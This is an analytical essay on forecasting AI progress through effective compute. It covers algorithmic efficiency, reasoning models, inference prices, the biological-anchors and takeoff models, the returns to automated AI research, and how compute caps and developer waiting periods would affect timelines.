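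By the same arithmetic, most single changes in model design can be left out. EfficientNet was 1.8 times as efficient as the best earlier image classifier in Hernandez and Brown's experiment, a gain its developers credited largely to an automated search for a better design. That gain would move a forecast date by less than three months. But batch normalisation cut the operations needed to reach one accuracy level 14-fold, according to its inventors. A gain of that size would move the date by almost a year, so a forecaster can't leave out all design changes.

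Small changes also add up. Five independent improvements of 1.25× would each move a date by only one month, but together they make a gain of 3×. If five such improvements arrive every year, they account for the entire algorithmic trend in the illustration. The test must therefore cover all the omitted factors together as well as each one separately. A measured rate of algorithmic progress already includes the usual stream of small improvements, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't add them again. Data likewise needs no separate term when the rate includes it.

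### Reasoning training

Reasoning models are a harder case. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, over GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. They used a curve fitted to the GPT models' scores against their pre-training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain from reasoning training was about 9×. Ho and Berg estimated a typical gain of around 10× across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, with estimates ranging from 1× to 100×. They thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to training compute.

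At a growth rate of 15× a year, a 10× gain equals ten months of growth, though estimates range from zero to 20 months. This is too large to omit from a three-year forecast, where the uncertainty from algorithmic efficiency is 14 months. In a ten-year forecast, the gain is less than a quarter of the corresponding uncertainty, so it meets the first condition for omission if it happens only once.

Only part of the gain comes from training, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which makes its output 10 to 20 times longer. Ho and Berg compared both modes with the model's predecessor, assuming that the two models differed mainly in reasoning training. On a log scale, they attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking, or about 3× each. A forecaster who enters the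 full 10× as algorithmic efficiency and then adds a factor for longer thinking counts the gain from longer thinking twice.

These estimates are rough because the fitted curve leaves out other improvements in pre-training, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small, and because the predecessor chosen for each reasoning model is partly a guess. The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. A forecast of that skill could leave out reasoning training, but a forecast of mathematical ability would need to include it.

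### From a detail to a main factor

Hernandez and Brown left the compute needed to run a model out of their study because they cared more about which systems developers could produce than about what those systems cost to use. This was reasonable in 2020. An image classifier performs the same number of operations for every image, so its user can't get a better answer by letting it run longer. The few figures they had also suggested that running a model was becoming more efficient about as fast as training one. The operations needed to classify an image at AlexNet's level had fallen 18-fold in five years, so efficiency had doubled every 15 months, compared with every 16 months for training.

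Post-training also looked minor by some measures. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard benchmarks, so someone forecasting scores on those benchmarks in 2022 could have left post-training out without losing much accuracy.

Forecasts can no longer safely leave out post-training or the computing power spent when a model is used. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capabilities increasingly come from these two sources, although larger initial training runs still help. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its index of capabilities before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress on METR's time horizon also sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A forecast fitted to the earlier trend in Epoch's index would have fallen behind by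 about 7 points a year.

The timing doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since developers also improved their data and other methods. But a one-off gain would raise scores without making the later trend steeper, so a lasting increase in the rate suggests a factor that keeps growing. If such a factor grows fast enough, it fails the first condition at every horizon.

A part of training compute can become important in the same way. Suppose pre-training takes 1 unit of compute throughout, and reinforcement learning starts at 0.2 units. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.2 units to 3, a factor of 2.5. A second tenfold increase raises it to 21 units, a further factor of 7. A forecaster who tracked only pre-training would miss a sixth of the total at the start and more than 95% of it at the end. The growth rate of a small component can therefore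 matter more than its present size, and a forecaster has to repeat the test when that rate changes.

### The price of using a model

Longer answers would matter less if the price of running models fell fast enough to offset their extra cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of a complete benchmark run, which reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on most of the tests.

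The analysis separates the causes of falling prices using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps the price of running these models close to the cost of the hardware, so their prices should mostly reflect technical progress. The competition column below shows the fall in price for all models divided by the fall for open-weight ones. The hardware column uses an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year.

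| Benchmark | Total fall in price per year | Competition | Cheaper hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 1.15× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

On a log scale, competition accounts for 9% of the fall in prices on the science questions and 37% on the mathematics problems. A price forecast could leave competition out for science but not for mathematics, although the estimates are too uncertain to show that the two tests differ. The 90% intervals for the algorithmic gain alone run from about 1.5× to 7× on science and 1.4× to 8× on mathematics. That gain is in the cost of running models and includes distillation, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of training efficiency.

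Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3× and 18× a year. The two trends are compatible because each new record took much more computation than the last. To see how much of the progress went with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the trend in scores with and without an adjustment for price. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

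| Benchmark | Gain per year | Gain per year at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Mock AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 1.1 | 0.89 |

About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending on running the models, compared with less than a fifth of the progress on the other two tests. The result for the science questions is uncertain, though, because adjusting for price made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set a new record on those questions.

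A model may be able to do a task years before the task becomes cheap. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the price fell 5× to 10× a year, it would take three to four years to reach $3. Forecasters can ignore that fall in price if they want to know when any system will solve the puzzles, but not if they want to know when businesses will use such a system.

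### Ranking factors by the uncertainty they cause

The first condition depends on how a factor compares with the uncertainty in the rest of the forecast. When a forecast has many uncertain inputs, forecasters can use simulation to make this comparison directly. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli studied whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress without more compute or staff. He ran a model many times with different plausible input values, and the acceleration occurred in 49% of the runs.

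Tadepalli then calculated how much learning the true value of an input would reduce the uncertainty. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth. For this question, a forecaster gains more from a better estimate of efficiency progress than from better estimates of all the other inputs.

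The ranking covers only the inputs Tadepalli included. In his model, "compute" means the computation that runs the AI researchers, and he leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

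## Forecasts and compute limits that depend on both factors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, known as "biological anchors", is probably the most influential forecast built on effective compute. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then asked when somebody could afford it. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, three inputs multiply:

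effective compute = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, then level off at about 1% of the output of the largest national economy. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

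### Cotra's halving times and ceilings

The requirement comes from six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The lowest is the computation a human brain performs before adulthood, and the highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Three others assume a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain does, and differ in whether the tasks it must learn last seconds, weeks or years. The sixth assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

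Each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own ceiling on the total gain:

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling on the gain | Years to the ceiling at Cotra's rate | Years at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100× | 23 | 4 |
| Network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100× | 20 | 4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000× | 30 | 6 |
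| Network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000× | 20 | 6 |
| Network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000× | 27 | 8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000× | 33 | 10 |

Cotra assumed a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, which means efficiency grows 1.2× to 1.4× a year. She lengthened Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time to allow for tuning to benchmarks. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

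Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. He drew on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, the author of a later model. The two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. They were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but left out the growing length of training runs. They also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or 3×.

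A short calculation supports Alexander's diagnosis. He describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6× growth a year and 12 years at 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises growth to 8.3× a year and closes the gap in 13 years, so that correction accounts for most of the difference.

But this calculation puts no ceiling on efficiency gains. At 3× a year, efficiency would rise 1.6-million-fold in 13 years, far beyond the highest ceiling Cotra allowed. If a forecaster corrected the halving times but kept the ceilings, the gains would run out by about 2030 for every anchor. For the anchor with medium-length tasks, efficiency in 2050 would be the same as under Cotra's slower rate, which reaches the 1,000× ceiling by 2040. The low ceilings therefore matter as much as the slow rates for any date beyond the next few years.

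A test with other people's inputs points the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model:

| Input after 2025 | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
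| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, yet their inputs delayed the forecast arrival of transformative AI by 40 years. The largest cause was slower growth in spending. Lowering their rate of algorithmic progress to account for the difference between image classification and transformative AI hardly changed the forecast. The ceilings on efficiency probably explain this too, because once efficiency reaches its limit, only compute can keep growing.

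They had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that training costs had already passed that figure in 2023. Their answers on algorithmic progress were also a poor fit for the model, because the question covered only ImageNet and the years to 2030.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander still regards the method as a success because effective compute was a good measure of progress and the error was in the inputs. A sceptic could reply that a model whose median moves by decades when its inputs change mostly reflects its author's guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a narrower criticism that is easier to act on. Cotra had entered the rates as single numbers, so the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

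### A ceiling with a range

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 does roughly what Hobbhahn asked for. It runs many simulated futures, and each one draws its own rates and limits. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

efficiency gain × spending × FLOP per dollar > required FLOP

Epoch AI derived its compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. It asked how well a model would have to predict text before a human judge could no longer tell the model's scientific papers from an expert's.

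The central rate of algorithmic progress is about 1.8× a year, based on the adjusted vision rate described earlier. The simulation's published specification still uses a vision rate of 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×, which would raise the central rate to 2.3×. Algorithmic gains also have a ceiling, with a median of about 160,000× over the methods of the early 2020s and an 80% interval from under 200× to about a trillion times.

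At 1.8× a year, efficiency would take almost 20 years to reach the median ceiling, so the limit has little effect on the model's median date of 2029 but matters much more for the late dates. Spending is also limited, to a share of world output, as are the gains from specialised chips. In simulations with a high compute requirement, all three can reach their limits, and further progress then depends on economic growth. The model gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, but the 90th percentile is 2084, and in 9% of the simulations it does not arrive this century.

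The median is 21 years earlier than Cotra's, but the algorithmic rate is only moderately faster, so most of the difference has to come from the requirement and the other inputs. Epoch AI presents the result as an extrapolation, not as its overall view, and warns that such models can give too much weight to very late dates, partly because they leave out the effect of AI on AI research.

### When AI helps with the research

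In Cotra's model and in the Direct Approach, efficiency improves at a rate that the forecaster chooses in advance. Davidson's 2023 model sets the compute requirement the same way Cotra's does but lets AI systems do part of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI, so the developer finishes slightly sooner. If later systems do half of the work, and only the human half takes time, research goes twice as fast.

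Davidson's addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox later updated the same model, starting from a version that put full automation of the economy in about 2040. Epoch AI's better measurements of the two factors' growth rates brought that date forward by about six years, to late 2034. This was somewhat less than the ten-year shift from Davidson's feedback. Crox reached a date of about 2030 only by also accounting for how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

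*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes its model as a successor to Cotra's and Davidson's. The December 2025 version predicted an AI that can do nearly all of a developer's coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than the group's previous model. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to physical limits that the earlier version underweighted, such as electricity, data centre construction and chip supply.

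The group has since reversed direction. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

### An equation for research output

Better algorithms come from people who have ideas and from experiments that test them, and the experiments use compute. A simple equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, includes both:

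growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

R is research effort, L is the amount of research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and θ is a constant. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when effort increases, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the easier improvements run out.

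For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β have to grow at the same pace. This gives

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency. The equation also shows why, in the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, algorithmic progress follows the growth of experiment compute. If K and L both stop growing, A keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

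Now suppose that AI systems do all the research labour on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that a twofold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or equally capable ones twice as fast. L is then proportional to A. If labour is all that matters (a = 1), R is proportional to A as well, and

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates even with no new chips. With λ = 1, r = 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the next three doublings take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. With r = 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

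The threshold for acceleration is higher when research also depends on experiments. With K fixed, R grows only as A^a, so r must be above 1/a instead of 1. If labour and experiments have equal weight (a = 1/2), r must be above 2.

Past growth rates give a rough estimate of r, but only for a given weight. The next table assumes research compute has grown 4× a year and research staff 1.5× a year. The staff figure is only illustrative, and the calculation treats past growth as steady.

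| Weight on labour (a) | r needed for acceleration | r if efficiency grew 3× a year | r if efficiency grew 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If experiments hardly matter, automated research accelerates easily whether efficiency has grown 3× or 10× a year. It doesn't accelerate at either rate if experiments have three-quarters of the weight. Between these cases, acceleration depends on which rate is right, and the evidence from published models can't settle that. This is consistent with Karthik Tadepalli's simulations, in which acceleration occurred about half the time and depended most on the rate of efficiency progress.

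### Whether fixed compute would stop the acceleration

The equation also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, at a constant rate. People who expect acceleration think labour can replace a good deal of compute. Thousands of tireless AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, stop failing experiments early and learn more from the results. They could also work on problems that need little compute, such as writing faster low-level code.

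Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a test consists of training a model to a fixed level of performance, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many tests. Effective experiment compute then grows with A, as labour does, and the threshold for r falls back to 1.

The opposing case is that the most informative experiments are large. A developer who wants to know whether a method works in a run of 10^26 FLOP may have to test it at a hundredth of that scale, which takes 10^24 FLOP however efficient the method is. Extra researchers would then have to wait for the same chips. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of experiment compute, R can't grow while K is fixed, and no value of r produces acceleration.

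Experience partly supports both sides. Muon worked well in short speedruns before it helped to train large models, but small experiments badly understate the gains from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Past data can't easily separate the two views, because the leading companies have increased their staff and compute together, and nobody has yet run a frontier laboratory with abundant research labour and a fixed stock of chips.

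My table and the arguments about scale suggest that acceleration on fixed compute is possible but far from assured.

 

### A cap on training compute

Several proposals for slowing AI would limit the compute used in any one training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate about a limit of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Algorithmic efficiency could still improve under such a limit.

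If efficiency grows 3× a year at any scale, five years of progress give a capped run the reach of one 243 times as large. The cap holds far better if most gains depend on scale. In the earlier example with η = 0.5, new methods alone contribute only 1.3× a year. The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP and also shows how far a regulator would have to lower it to keep the reach constant:

| Years after the cap | Reach at 3× a year | Cap that keeps reach constant | Reach if gains depend on scale | Cap that keeps reach constant |
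|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

In the scale-dependent case, lowering the cap also shrinks the gain from existing methods, so a small reduction goes further.

A compute cap that falls as algorithms improve becomes harder to enforce, because more people can afford a training run that exceeds it. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP in five years. If FLOP per dollar also grows 1.49× a year, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would then cost about $56,000.

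The years after GPT-4 offer a partial test, because the best models improved with little growth in training compute. But the companies' total research compute grew quickly, so this shows only that a limit on the size of a training run can leave plenty of room for progress. Such a limit might even speed up the search for better methods by freeing chips for experiments. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would restrict K as well as C. The AI Futures Project prefers this second kind of limit, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

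Lifting a cap could cause a sudden jump. Some people argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would slow algorithms only slightly and hardware not at all, so developers would use all the accumulated progress at once when it ended. The size of the jump depends on how much companies spend in the meantime. At the growth rates given earlier, runs after five years could be about 7 times as large from cheaper chips alone, or about 3,000 times as large if companies also kept raising their spending, though they would have less reason to raise it while the cap lasted.

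ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a country giving up part of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests, because each step in capability requires multiplying compute. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a developer that gives up half of its training compute falls three months behind, and one that gives up three-quarters falls six months behind. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones.

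That calculation leaves out experiments. If the developer's research compute is also halved permanently, algorithmic efficiency gradually falls below the path it would otherwise have followed. With equal weights on labour and experiments and an r of 1.2, the eventual loss is about five months instead of three.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling, but thinks the true figure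 is slightly higher.

The number is so small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. The delay holds back one large use of compute (C) for six weeks, while algorithmic efficiency (A) keeps growing and new chips keep arriving. At 15× a year, effective compute grows by 37% in six weeks, so a developer who starts late can train a correspondingly better model and return to the earlier trend when the run ends.

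The developer can't recover the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. It would lose two to three days, or 5 to 7% of six weeks, if the new model made research 5 to 7% faster than the current one does and the company recovered everything else. This arithmetic only illustrates how the factors could combine and is not the Project's own calculation.

Waiting periods act on that feedback directly. Amodei proposes that, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers should not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect:

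| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait has a much larger modelled effect than a six-week delay to one run because the wait applies to every new model for as long as AI is taking over the research, whereas the training delay happens once. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small model improvements, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. They also depend on how much AI speeds up research in the model. If experiments limit progress more than they do in the model, waiting periods would achieve less, and limits on research compute would achieve more.
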